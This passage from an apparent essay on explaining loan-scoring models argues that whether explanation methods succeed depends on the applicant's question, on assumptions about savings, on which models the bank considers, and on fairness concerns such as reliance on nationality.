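The table depends on decisions that cannot be made by testing. Consider the model x₁ + x₂ − 7, which gives the applicant −2 before the raise and −1 after it. All three methods return the same explanation for this model as for the reference. That is correct if the applicant wants to know whether the raise would help. If the applicant wants to know whether it would secure the loan, the answer is yes for the reference and no for this model, so all three methods fail unless the bank also reveals the score. Whether this pair of models belongs under "same" or "different" therefore depends on the applicant's question.

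Assuming that everything else stayed the same is also a choice. If the applicant would save part of the raise, the relevant comparison might be with (5, 1.5), and a model that penalizes savings could reverse the answer. The bank would have to ask the applicant what they would do or predict it.

Then someone has to decide which models to include. If a bank constrains its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, it can drop several rows, as in the earlier loan example. With an unrestricted neural network, the bank can't rule out the bend at $45,000 without checking, though it could also estimate how rare such bends are and accept some wrong advice. The acceptable amount depends on how badly a mistake would harm the applicant, and the bank isn't well placed to judge that alone.

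The applicant may also have a different question, such as whether the model discriminates against them. Advice about income is then no use to them. They need an explanation that distinguishes a model that relies on nationality from one that doesn't, and for that purpose two models that treat income in opposite ways may count as the same.
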